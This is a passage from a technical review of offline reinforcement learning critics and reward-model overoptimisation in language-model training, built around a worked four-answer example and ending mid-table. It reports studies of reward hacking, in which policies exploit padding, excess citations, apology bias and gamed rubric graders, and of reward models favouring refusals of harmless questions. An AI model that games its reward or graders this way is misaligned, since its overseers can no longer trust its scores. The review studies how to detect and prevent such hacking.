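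CQL also did well on mazes that required the robot to join parts of different recorded routes. On one medium-sized maze it scored 61.2, while every earlier method in the comparison scored zero. This shows the benefit of bootstrapping, which lets a critic learn that the start of one route leads to the useful end of another, whereas imitation can only repeat the routes in the data.

On Atari games, CQL's advantage was greatest when data were scarce. With 1% of an agent's training record, it scored 14,012 on Q*bert, compared with 384 for the best alternative. With 10% of the record, it still led on three of the five games but trailed on the other two.

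### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) presents implicit Q-learning (IQL), which trains the critic without evaluating unseen actions. IQL estimates the value of the better actions among those in the data. Using the next logged action in the target would also avoid unseen actions, but the critic would then learn the value of the logging policy, including its mistakes.

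It uses two functions. Q(s, a) predicts the value of a logged action, and V(s) summarises the values of the logged actions in a state. IQL fits V with an asymmetric squared error. With u = Q(s, a) − V(s), the loss is

τ × u² if u is positive, and (1 − τ) × u² if u is negative

At τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average. At τ = 0.9, an action valued above V counts nine times as much as one equally far below it, so V moves towards the values of the better actions. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best action that has a nonzero probability in the data. The target for Q is then r + γ × V(s′), which involves no untried action.

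Keeping V separate from Q also prevents lucky outcomes from inflating V. If V were fitted directly to rewards and next states, a poor action that happened to turn out well once could raise it. Q averages over such luck first, and V is then fitted by comparing the Q-values of different actions.

Finally, IQL trains a policy to imitate the logged actions, weighting each by exp(b × (Q − V)), where b is a setting. Better actions get more weight, but an action absent from the data gets none.

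To show why bootstrapping matters, Kostrikov and colleagues built a small maze and a dataset containing one ideal route and 99 random ones. Methods that only evaluated the logging policy gave poor directions far from the goal, because the random routes dominated their averages. IQL's values were close to the true optimum. On D4RL's walking and running tasks, IQL and CQL had similar total scores, 692 and 699. IQL did better on the mazes, 378 against 304, and trained about four times as fast.

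IQL doesn't penalize C for being rare. With about 100 recorded Cs, its Q estimate for C would be close to 1.0. But the later stages make little use of that estimate when the log is nearly deterministic. At τ = 0.9, the setting IQL used for the D4RL mazes, V for the example prompt is 0.799, which is almost exactly A's value. Raising τ to 0.999 gives 0.813, and even 0.9999 gives 0.897. A τ that high also makes training harder and more sensitive to errors in Q.

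The final imitation step has a similar limit. With b = 10, the value used for the mazes, C gets about seven times A's weight, which raises C's probability from 0.01% to about 0.07%. The researchers cap the weights at 100, so no choice of b could raise C's probability above about 1% in one round. IQL would rate C as the best answer, but the policy it produces would still almost always give A.

### The cost of marking down rare actions

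Pessimism helps when the neglected actions really are bad. *SeqRoute* (2026) uses CQL to choose which language model should handle each request under a limited budget. The records contain few cases of calling an expensive 70-billion-parameter model when little money is left, and that choice exhausts the budget. An ordinary critic might overrate it because it is rare, but CQL is designed to give it a lower value.

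The same deduction applies to rare actions that are good. In the example, CQL's formula depends on C's share of the log, not on how many times C occurs. A log of a billion answers would contain 100,000 Cs, which is ample evidence of their quality, but at α = 0.001 C's value would be just as low. The extra evidence helps only if the user lowers α, which the theory allows as the data grow.

The choice of α largely determines how much the final policy uses C. Kumar and colleagues show that, in the version of CQL where μ is the policy, the best policy maximises its estimated reward minus the deduction. The table gives that policy for the example log.

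| α | Probability of C | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1% | 0.802 |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 0.820 |
| 0.00001 | 100% | 1.000 |

The smallest α is best here because the log's average reward for C is correct. But that α would also protect least against an answer with a few records whose rewards are high by chance.

Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that conservative methods wrongly treat scarce samples much like missing ones. They trained CQL on million-step mixtures of random and expert data for two simulated robots, and its performance fell as the random share rose from 50% to 90%. This fits their explanation, but the amount of expert data also fell from 500,000 steps to 100,000, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of rarity from that of having less expert data.

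Their remedy groups similar records, samples the smaller groups more often, and reduces CQL's deduction for policies that differ moderately from the data. To limit the risk, it adds a penalty on unseen actions where the estimates are uncertain. They report results better than or competitive with earlier methods on most tasks. But the remedy depends on having some records of the good action. If C never appears in the log, neither resampling nor a smaller deduction can distinguish it from D.

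### How language-model training lost its critics

Early reinforcement learning from human feedback used a critic alongside the language model, usually a copy of the model with an extra output that predicted the reward. Because critics took a lot of compute and were hard to train, developers of reasoning models then largely switched to group-average methods such as GRPO, which *Trust the Critic More* (Wen, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) describes as the dominant approach.

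*Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) describes two problems that developers accepted when they dropped learned critics. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, so a proof that fails because of one slip near the end loses credit for all its correct steps. Training also has to wait for the slowest response in each group, which is a particular problem for agents because their tasks can take very different amounts of time.

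A critic can assign credit to individual tokens in two main ways. If the only reward comes at the end, the two extremes are

final reward − V(text before the token)

and

V(text including the token) − V(text before the token)

In the first formula, the critic supplies only a baseline, so its errors make the updates noisier but don't change their average direction. In the second, the critic's predictions replace the final reward, so its errors can move the policy in the wrong direction. The setting λ mixes the two, with λ = 1 giving the first formula and λ = 0 the second.

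In long responses, advantage estimates can rely heavily on the critic even when λ is near 1. At λ = 0.99, the final reward has a weight of only 0.00004 in the advantage of a token 1,000 steps from the end, and the rest depends on the critic's predictions along the way.

### Making critics stable again

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, traced several failures using the stability test applied to DPPO, on problems the model could already solve. Their critics often predicted values outside the range 0 to 1, although every reward was 0 or 1. Restricting the critics' output to this range removed the impossible predictions and stabilised training.

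Bootstrapped targets caused another failure. At λ = 0.99, the target contained the critic's own earlier predictions, so the critic could match it closely without predicting the actual rewards. The usual measure of fit rose to nearly perfect while policy training remained unstable. Training the critic on the final reward instead solved this, but made the targets noisier. The full method also adjusts λ to the length of each response and does not rescale the advantages.

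In larger tests on mathematics, with models of up to 30 billion parameters, the method matched or beat a group-average baseline. It used one response per prompt, while the baseline used 16. The total number of responses was the same, so the method covered more prompts.

Critics are also being used again to train agents. In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) train on each response as soon as it finishes. They update the critic twice for every policy update so that it keeps up with the policy, train it on more data beforehand, and freeze its attention layers, which had been the main source of instability. On a 30-billion-parameter model, this method scored about four points higher on mathematics benchmarks than GRPO with the same clipping rule, and 29.8% compared with 27.0% on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of software repair.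 The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used the method in its agent training.

Training with one response per prompt is also possible without a critic. *FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares each reward with the average across a batch of different prompts. With limits on policy change and on updates from long failed responses, training stayed stable for 6,000 updates on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 1,450 on a 30-billion-parameter one. This baseline takes little compute, but it treats a poor answer to an easy prompt the same as a good answer to a hard one when both earn the same reward.

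Another way to improve a critic is to show it information hidden from the policy, such as the correct answer. Venkatraman and colleagues tested such critics in four experiments on a 4-billion-parameter model, and these critics beat ordinary ones in all four. The gain was largest on Sudoku, where an ordinary critic must almost solve the puzzle to judge whether a move is good. A critic given the other responses in the group and their rewards, instead of an answer, still beat both an ordinary critic and a group average on a task about predicting what programs do. Qi and colleagues also found that reference answers sped up learning, but on a small dataset the model began to overfit sooner.

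### Replacing the final reward with a critic

These methods still run every response to its end. For some problems, Wen and colleagues instead let the critic replace the final reward. Their method, AC2, cuts an earlier response at a random point and generates 16 continuations of up to 10,000 tokens each, which the critic then scores. The advantage of a continuation is its score minus the group's average.

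AC2 relies on the critic for a problem only if the critic's recent average error is low across all problems, its last recorded error on that problem is even lower, and the policy has solved the problem at least once. A quarter of the cases that meet these conditions still run to the end so that the researchers can check the critic. When possible, AC2 also gives the critic a correct solution from an earlier attempt.

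On a benchmark of 60 olympiad-level proof problems, AC2 raised a 4-billion-parameter model's peak score to 20.6%, versus 18.5% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's best score using 2.5 times less computation to generate text. Checking the critic on each problem seems important. A variant with this check scored 15.3% at step 40, but the same variant scored 13.1% when it relied on the critic for every problem once the critic's overall error was low. Shorter continuations of 2,000 tokens also gave worse results, probably because the critic had less progress to evaluate.

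The critic's predictions for unfinished responses still differed from the average final reward by 0.21 on average. Averaging its scores over 16 continuations reduced this error to 0.065, but its advantage estimates for individual continuations had a correlation of only 0.39 with those computed from final rewards, partly because final rewards are noisy too. AC2's success suggests that an imprecise critic can be useful when it scores many continuations and researchers keep checking it.

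### The actions that remain unscored

A group average can't score answer C until the policy produces it along with other answers for comparison. A critic removes the need for the other answers. If it correctly predicts a value of 0.794 for the prompt, a single sample of C gets an advantage of +0.206.

But the methods above also apply the critic only to text that the policy has generated. In principle, a developer could add an untried token to a partial response and ask the critic for the value of the result. This would cost one more evaluation for each alternative and would score C without waiting for it. (For an answer one token long, asking the grader would be simpler, so this matters mainly for choices in the middle of a response.)

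The estimate would then suffer from extrapolation error, because the critic was trained on text that follows the policy's usual choices. AC2's average error on unfinished responses is 0.21, already as large as C's whole advantage, even though those responses came from the policy itself. AC2 also does not apply the critic to problems the policy has never solved, where a neglected action could matter most.

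Showing the critic a correct answer could make its judgement of an untried token more reliable. If the reference answer is C, a critic that has never seen the policy produce C might still recognise a step towards it. But someone must already know the right answer, and in that case supervised training on C raises its probability more directly.

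## How reward models score responses the policy rarely gives

A reward model can score answer C from its text alone, even if the policy rarely gives that answer. But the score depends on what the model learned from human comparisons, which rarely include C.

### What comparisons determine

Training adjusts the scores so that the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula gives the annotators' recorded choices the highest possible probability. This fit uses only the responses in the dataset, most of which the policy generated before reinforcement learning.

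Suppose annotators compare 100,000 pairs of answers drawn from the example policy. About 98,000 pairs are A against A and carry no information. About 1,980 are A against B, easily enough to show that A is better. Only about 20 are A against C, and D appears in about one in 5,000 such datasets.

C's true reward is 1.0 and A's is 0.8, so annotators would prefer C to A 55% of the time, and C has about a one in four chance of losing most of its 20 comparisons. If it wins nine and loses 11, its best-fitting score is about 0.2 below A's, because log(9/11) is about −0.2. This gives C its score of 0.6 in the example.

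D's score of 3.0 must come from generalisation, since it can't come from comparisons with D. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual design, a language model whose last layer turns internal features of the text into one number. If that layer is a weighted sum, fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the feature differences between the two responses in each pair. The data can't determine the weight of a feature that never differs within a pair. A feature that usually accompanies better answers gets a positive weight, and that same weight applies when a response has ten times as much of the feature.

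Developers have found such errors in practice. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. In *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), a reward model for harmlessness favoured refusals even of harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. A separate reward model penalised the same refusals.

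### Accuracy on held-out pairs

Developers usually test a reward model on comparisons they kept out of training. In the example, the reward model would rank about 99% of held-out pairs of different answers correctly, because nearly all of them compare A with B. It would get the same result if D's score were 0 or 300.

Benchmarks have a similar weakness. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that its scores only roughly predicted training results. Reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, but policies performed significantly worse when the reward model was built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts.

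A more accurate reward model can train a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size, but judges that answered immediately produced the better policy in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate test, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

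Another learned judge determined which policies counted as better. It also answered without reasoning and may have shared the simpler judges' preferences. A different model preferred the simpler judges' policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive.

A reward model can score an unfamiliar response too low or too high, and optimisation selects for the overestimates, as it does with critics. Any method that seeks high scores and can find D will favour it, because the reward model overrates it. The reward model also underrates C, but this just means that training leaves C rare.

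### The KL-penalised optimum

Developers usually discourage large departures from the reference policy, the model as it was before reinforcement learning. Training then maximises

average score − β × KL divergence from the reference policy

The KL divergence is again an average log probability ratio, here the trained policy's probability over the reference policy's, and the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give the exact solution:

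p(a) = ref(a) × exp(score(a)/β) / Σ ref(b) × exp(score(b)/β)

Here ref(a) is the reference probability of response a, and the sum runs over all responses b. The table uses the example policy as the reference.

| Answer | Reference probability | Score | Optimum, β = 0.2 | Optimum, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.99% | 0.8 | 99.94% | 21.6% |
| B | 1% | 0.2 | 0.05% | 0.0005% |
| C | 0.01% | 0.6 | 0.004% | 0.0003% |
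| D | 0.0000001% | 3.0 | 0.006% | 78.4% |
| Expected true reward | 0.794 | | 0.800 | 0.173 |

Halving the coefficient β from 0.2 to 0.1 takes D from negligible to dominant. A policy that always gives D has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000,000), or 20.7, so its penalty is 4.1 at β = 0.2 and 2.1 at β = 0.1. D's score is 2.2 higher than A's, which exceeds the smaller penalty but not the larger one. D overtakes A when β falls below about 0.106.

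The penalty grows only with the logarithm of a response's rarity. If D were a thousand times rarer, the penalty for always giving it would rise by 0.69 at β = 0.1, and a slightly larger scoring error would offset the increase.

The penalty also limits the probability of good rare answers. With the true rewards and β = 0.1, C's optimal probability is only 0.07%. C becomes more likely than A only if β is below about 0.022, but with the flawed scores, a β that low would give D practically all the probability.

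*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can score arbitrarily high on the penalised objective while being no more useful than the reference policy. Errors are heavy-tailed when their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as their size grows. The optimal policy does improve on the reference policy if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality.

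### How sampled training reaches overrated responses

The 78% figure applies to a perfect optimiser over all possible answers. Training on samples can't reward an answer that is never sampled, so the example policy would almost certainly settle on A at either coefficient.

The four-answer example has no answer partway between A and D, but real responses often differ by degrees. Suppose D is a ten-sentence answer with padding in every sentence, and the policy pads each sentence independently with probability 0.126. The policy then pads all ten sentences in one answer in a billion, but it pads at least one sentence in 74% of answers. Let each padded sentence add 0.22 to the reward model's score and subtract 0.08 from the true reward, so that an unpadded answer matches A and a fully padded one matches D.

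Nearly every group of eight now contains answers with different amounts of padding, and the more padded ones get higher advantages. If a single logit controls the padding in each sentence, about 50 exact gradient steps at a learning rate of 1 raise the padding probability to 0.5. After about 110 steps it reaches 0.9, and 35% of answers are fully padded. The average score has risen from 1.08 to 2.78, while the average true reward has fallen from 0.70 to 0.08. Each small increase in padding made the next one easier to sample, so the policy could reach full padding without sampling a fully padded answer at the start.

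The KL penalty also protects less against this gradual route. Setting β = 0.2 kept the isolated D at 0.006%, but at the same β the optimal padding probability is 30%, more than double its starting value.

During training, the policy starts to produce answers unlike those in the reward model's data. Fewer than one in 200 of the original answers had five or more padded sentences, but after 110 steps nearly all of the policy's answers do. The reward model scores these answers by extrapolating from ones with little padding, where some extra text may well have been a sign of a more thorough answer.

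Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest score, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 8 nats for 8,192 draws. In reinforcement learning, the divergence can keep growing because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

### The 2022 overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as that distance grows. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to provide the "true" scores instead. They used 100,000 comparisons labelled by this model to train and validate smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each small model, mostly without a KL penalty.

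The small model's score kept rising, but the true score rose and then fell, a pattern known as overoptimisation. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

true score = d × (a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the experiment. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the true score peaked later and higher. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models were barely better than chance.

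If the small model's errors were just independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring responses would still improve true quality, though by less than the scores suggested. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the decline in true quality mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

Rafailov and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in performance with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. Runs that allowed large departures from the reference policy often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse.

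### How much optimisation the data can support

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the number of comparisons to this picture. They prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimisation has nothing reliable to work with.

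They tested the dependence on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model providing the true scores. The formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in peak gains, although a fit to log M without the square root did almost as well. Returns diminish steeply in either form. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

Always giving D on the example prompt requires a divergence of 20.7. Taken literally, the rule allows that much only with about a billion comparisons. D would appear about twice in that many pairs, so annotators would have a chance to reject it.

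Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies in these experiments. They selected or reweighted responses from a pool of 8,192 per prompt, all drawn from the reference policy, so they didn't test whether a policy gradually moves toward overrated responses during training. Their proof that the gain is achievable also assumes an ideal reward model that gives unseen responses an average score. The proof shows what gain is possible with the data, but not how badly a reward model that overrates unseen responses will do.

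### Reward hacking measured in 2026

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) used a task whose true reward can be computed exactly, so it needed no stand-in judge. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked an action, citing the features that mattered. A search of all 124,416 possible inputs to the program showed which features those were.

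One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so an explanation that cited nearly every feature would always pass. After 150 training steps, the flawed reward was 0.940, while the true reward had fallen from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to 0.871. One late explanation cited eight features when three determined the outcome. The explanations didn't get unusually long, so a length check would have missed the problem.

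The measured damage was above zero in all ten replication runs, but its size varied and it was statistically clear in only seven. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that training exploits an overrated behaviour if the policy can reach it, as the padding example suggests. They could also detect the weakness before training by writing their own test explanations, including padded ones. The flawed reward scored the worse of two such explanations higher 21% of the time. Responses written as tests can therefore expose errors that would not show up in held-out samples from the policy.

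Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tracked reward hacking during training in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their policy answered medical and science questions, and a language model graded each answer against a checklist. At regular intervals, three stronger models judged whether the policy deserved the credit it had newly received on checklist items. With the weak grader GPT-4o-mini, the share of newly credited items that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

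The kinds of error hardly changed during training. The policy mostly made more of the mistakes the grader already accepted, such as meeting only one of two requirements in a checklist item. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450.

A grader's scores can stay close to a policy's true accuracy as the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a judge calibrated to estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. Over 100 steps and 25,600 answers, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This is encouraging, but 100 steps may be too few to reveal slower forms of reward hacking.

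### Automatic checkers

Programs that check answers aren't trained on comparisons, but people write them with certain outputs in mind. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes that generated code might pass every available test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. A checker can also reject a correct response. If C is correct but in a format the checker doesn't recognise, it scores zero and training makes it even rarer.

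*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, states that a training reward must not give wrong scores in any region a search can reach. A reward can agree closely with human judgement on ordinary outputs and still fail this requirement.

Adding checks to a reward can give the policy more ways to exploit it. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A reward based only on the form of the output strongly favoured refusals. After a 2-billion-parameter model was trained with this reward, a stronger model classed 42.6% of its outputs as reward hacking, and 48.1% on ambiguous questions. Matching keywords against a reference answer reduced these figures to 25.5% and 30.6%. Adding a second keyword check, meant to confirm that the response used evidence from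 the image, raised them to 27.7% and 36.7%, because the policy could mention plausible objects without looking for them in the image.

Larger models hacked less, but the problem remained. With the form-only reward, the rate for a 32-billion-parameter model was still 18.3%.

A stronger grader still can't penalise faults that its instructions omit. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the stronger grader, judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

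### Retraining on fresh samples

Developers can collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model on them. In the padding example, once the policy pads half its sentences, annotators will see many pairs in which one answer is more padded than the other, and their choices will show that padding makes answers worse. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should raise the final true score by b × d × log k. They assume that a and b stay the same in every round, but didn't test this.

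Retraining has to continue as long as the policy keeps changing. *No Free Checker* points out that a single correction stops holding after the next round of training. Fresh human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) reuse the old comparisons but give more weight to those whose responses the current policy is more likely to produce. On a summarisation task, this raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model.

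The reweighting may explain only a small part of that gain. To limit variance, the researchers flattened the weights so much that a pair that had become a billion times more likely would count at most about 2% more. They also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also can't supply information about D that the old comparisons don't contain.

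In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model sorts fresh responses into good and bad examples for its own training. This keeps its data current without new human labels. But if the reward model gave D a confident score of 3.0, it would count D as a good example and reinforce the mistake.

New human comparisons mainly correct the reward model's overestimates, because overrated answers become common during training and annotators then see them. An answer the reward model underrates stays rare, so new samples from the policy almost never include it. Correcting its score requires getting answers like it from another source.

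*Chasing the Tail* (2025) tested reward models trained on pairs of responses from a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reward model trained only on these pairs produced a policy with a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% when the pairs came from the policy being trained. Using both kinds of pairs raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the score on a medical benchmark unchanged. The way the pairs were formed may have limited the benefit. Comparisons determine only differences in score, so comparing two excellent answers shows which is better but not how far either is above the policy's usual answer. A comparison with the usual answer, such as C against A for the example prompt, would be more useful.

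## Pessimistic rewards and penalties for leaving the reference policy

Fresh comparisons correct a reward model only after the policy has started to exploit it. Developers can also prepare for errors they haven't found yet by marking down responses that the reward model has little basis for judging. This is pessimism, the idea behind conservative Q-learning, applied to a reward model:

pessimistic score = score − k × uncertainty

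The constant k sets the strength of the deduction. In the running example, the reward model gives D a score 2.2 higher than A's, so D still scores higher after the deductions unless its deduction exceeds A's by at least 2.2.

The same rule also puts C below A. With only 20 comparisons between C and A, the standard error of C's score relative to A's is about 0.45. Even if C had received its correct score of 1.0, subtracting one standard error would leave it at 0.55, below A. C would need about 100 comparisons to keep its lead. This deduction shrinks as evidence on C accumulates, even if C stays rare, whereas the deduction in conservative Q-learning depends on C's share of the data.

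An ordinary reward model returns a single number, so the uncertainty has to come from somewhere else.

### Ensembles and their shared errors

The most familiar method trains several reward models on different samples of the same comparisons and treats their disagreement as uncertainty. Coste and colleagues proposed three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the lowest, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three are limits or approximations of one formula:

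effective score = −β × log(average of exp(−score/β))

They derive it by imagining an adversary who can replace the ensemble's scores with a worse distribution but incurs a KL penalty for doing so. As β increases, the result moves from the lowest score to the average. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the average minus 1/(2β) times the variance. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same β as in the policy's KL penalty, which leaves no extra setting to tune.

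Suppose eight of ten reward models score D at 3.7 and the other two score it at 0.2. The average is 3.0 and the variance is 1.96.

| Rule | D's score at β = 1 | D's score at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lowest | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Average minus variance/(2β) | 2.0 | −6.8 |
| Full formula | 1.7 | 0.36 |

At β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a score far below that of any model in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the rule as a default, because it is hard to estimate more than a distribution's mean and variance from a small ensemble. Even the variance estimate is rough, with a typical error of 71% for five models.

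None of the rules helps if the models make the same mistake. If all ten score D at 3.0, the variance is zero and every rule returns 3.0. This is a realistic worry because the models usually share a base model and a dataset, which contains no comparisons with D. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking but their members can fail in the same way, and that the lowest score can work worse than the average when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike. Critics have the same problem, and taking the lowest estimate from 20 critics still produced huge overestimates.

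### Reward models that return a distribution

A single reward model can also provide an uncertainty estimate. One design treats the weights of the last layer as uncertain and returns a mean and a variance for the reward of each response. The uncertainty should be greatest for features that rarely differed within the training pairs. The variance can't reflect uncertainty about a feature that the earlier layers have discarded.

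Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward instead of one value. They use held-out data to adjust the intervals between quantiles so that a 90% interval contains the recorded reward about 90% of the time. They use the median as the score and the width of the interval as the measure of uncertainty.

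During training they leave the score alone and shrink the response's advantage, multiplying it by

signal variance / (signal variance + noise variance)

The noise variance comes from the width of the response's interval. The signal variance is the group's score variance minus the average noise variance. In the paper's example, a group of four contains a concise, useful answer scored 8 and a padded one scored 20. Ordinary GRPO gives the useful answer an advantage of −0.15 and the padded one +1.66. A wide interval around the padded answer would bring its advantage close to zero but leave it positive, so training would still favour such answers, though slowly.

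Pan and colleagues report tests of the reward model, but not of a policy trained against it. On the half of the UltraFeedback test responses with the narrowest intervals, the model's scores explained 79% of the variation in recorded rewards, compared with 77% for the best alternative and 56% for an ordinary model on a random half. They note that the intervals may become unreliable if the policy moves far from the data used to adjust them, which is when a warning about D would matter most.

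### Detecting outliers

Another approach looks for responses that are unlike ordinary ones. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) introduces InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response into an internal representation. Its training uses an information bottleneck, which keeps information that helps predict which response people preferred and penalises the rest. This is meant to discard incidental features, such as length, before the policy can exploit them.

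They then measured how far each response's representation lay from those of responses written before reinforcement learning. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where ordinary responses vary little. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking were distant outliers. Ordinary reward models didn't show this pattern. During training, the researchers reduced the reward by a multiple of this distance.

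The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the policy trained with InfoRM and the distance penalty, and how often it preferred the opponent, on prompts that test helpfulness. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Opponent's reward | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 60% to 11% | 81% to 8% | 74% to 10% |
| Ensemble, average | 51% to 14% | 48% to 16% | 38% to 20% |
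| Ensemble, lowest | 46% to 17% | 62% to 14% | 50% to 16% |
| Ensemble, average minus variance | 50% to 16% | 56% to 16% | 49% to 17% |
| InfoRM without the penalty | 28% to 24% | 32% to 19% | 32% to 28% |

The penalty adds little on these prompts, so most of the improvement comes from the reward model. The penalty added more on prompts that test harmlessness, where the Llama2 policy with the penalty beat the one without it 39% to 16%. The strongest competing ensemble rule was the lowest score on Llama2 and the average on the other two. GPT-4 both labelled the hacked responses and judged the final policies, so anything it tends to miss would affect both results.

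### A predictor trained on typical responses

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) adapts a method originally used to encourage exploration. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features from the text of typical responses. It predicts well on text like its training data and poorly on unfamiliar text, so its squared error can serve as the measure of uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block subtract this error from the reward, whereas exploration methods add it to attract the system to new situations.

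They trained the predictor without labels on a 3-billion-parameter model's answers to school mathematics problems from GSM8K. They then drew 512 responses to each test question and kept the one with the highest score.

| Score used to choose | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Familiarity alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Reward model minus the penalty | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

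On the two harder tests, the best rule ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar response. This is a strong result against reward hacking, but it is discouraging for finding rare answers that are better than the usual one, because a rule based on familiarity alone would never choose C over A.

Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the response that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required answer line. The penalty moved it to 996th place, while a short, correct response in the required format rose from 976th to first.

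The predictors that reproduced the reward model's features most closely reached 78% to 80% on GSM8K, while simpler ones reached 81% to 82%, probably because the more accurate predictors also predicted the features of unfamiliar text well. Predicting a random network's features instead gave at most 75% with 512 responses. Yu and colleagues conclude that the features need to carry meaning relevant to the task.

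### The chi-squared penalty

All these methods need an estimate of uncertainty for each response. A penalty on leaving the reference policy can do without one by treating rarity under that policy as a sign that the score is unreliable. The KL penalty does this weakly, since it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, whereas the chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio's square:

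chi-squared = average over reference responses of (p(a)/ref(a) − 1)²

Here p(a) is the new policy's probability for response a and ref(a) is the reference policy's. A policy that always gives D has a chi-squared divergence of about a billion. If training maximises the average score minus β/2 times chi-squared, with β = 0.1, the penalty for that policy is 50 million, compared with 2.1 under the KL penalty. If D were a thousand times rarer under the reference policy, the chi-squared penalty would be a thousand times larger.

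Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give the exact solution:

p(a) = ref(a) × max(0, (score(a) − λ)/β)

The cut-off λ is the value that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response scoring below the cut-off gets zero probability. Above it, probability rises linearly with the score instead of exponentially.

In the example, the cut-off at β = 0.1 is 0.699. D's ratio is (3.0 − 0.699)/0.1, so D becomes about 23 times as likely as before, which is still about one in 43 million. C, underrated at 0.6, falls below the cut-off and gets probability zero. The table compares this with the result if the reward model scored C correctly at 1.0 but still overrated D.

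| Answer | Reference | Actual scores, β = 0.1 | C scored 1.0, β = 0.1 | C scored 1.0, β = 0.00004 |
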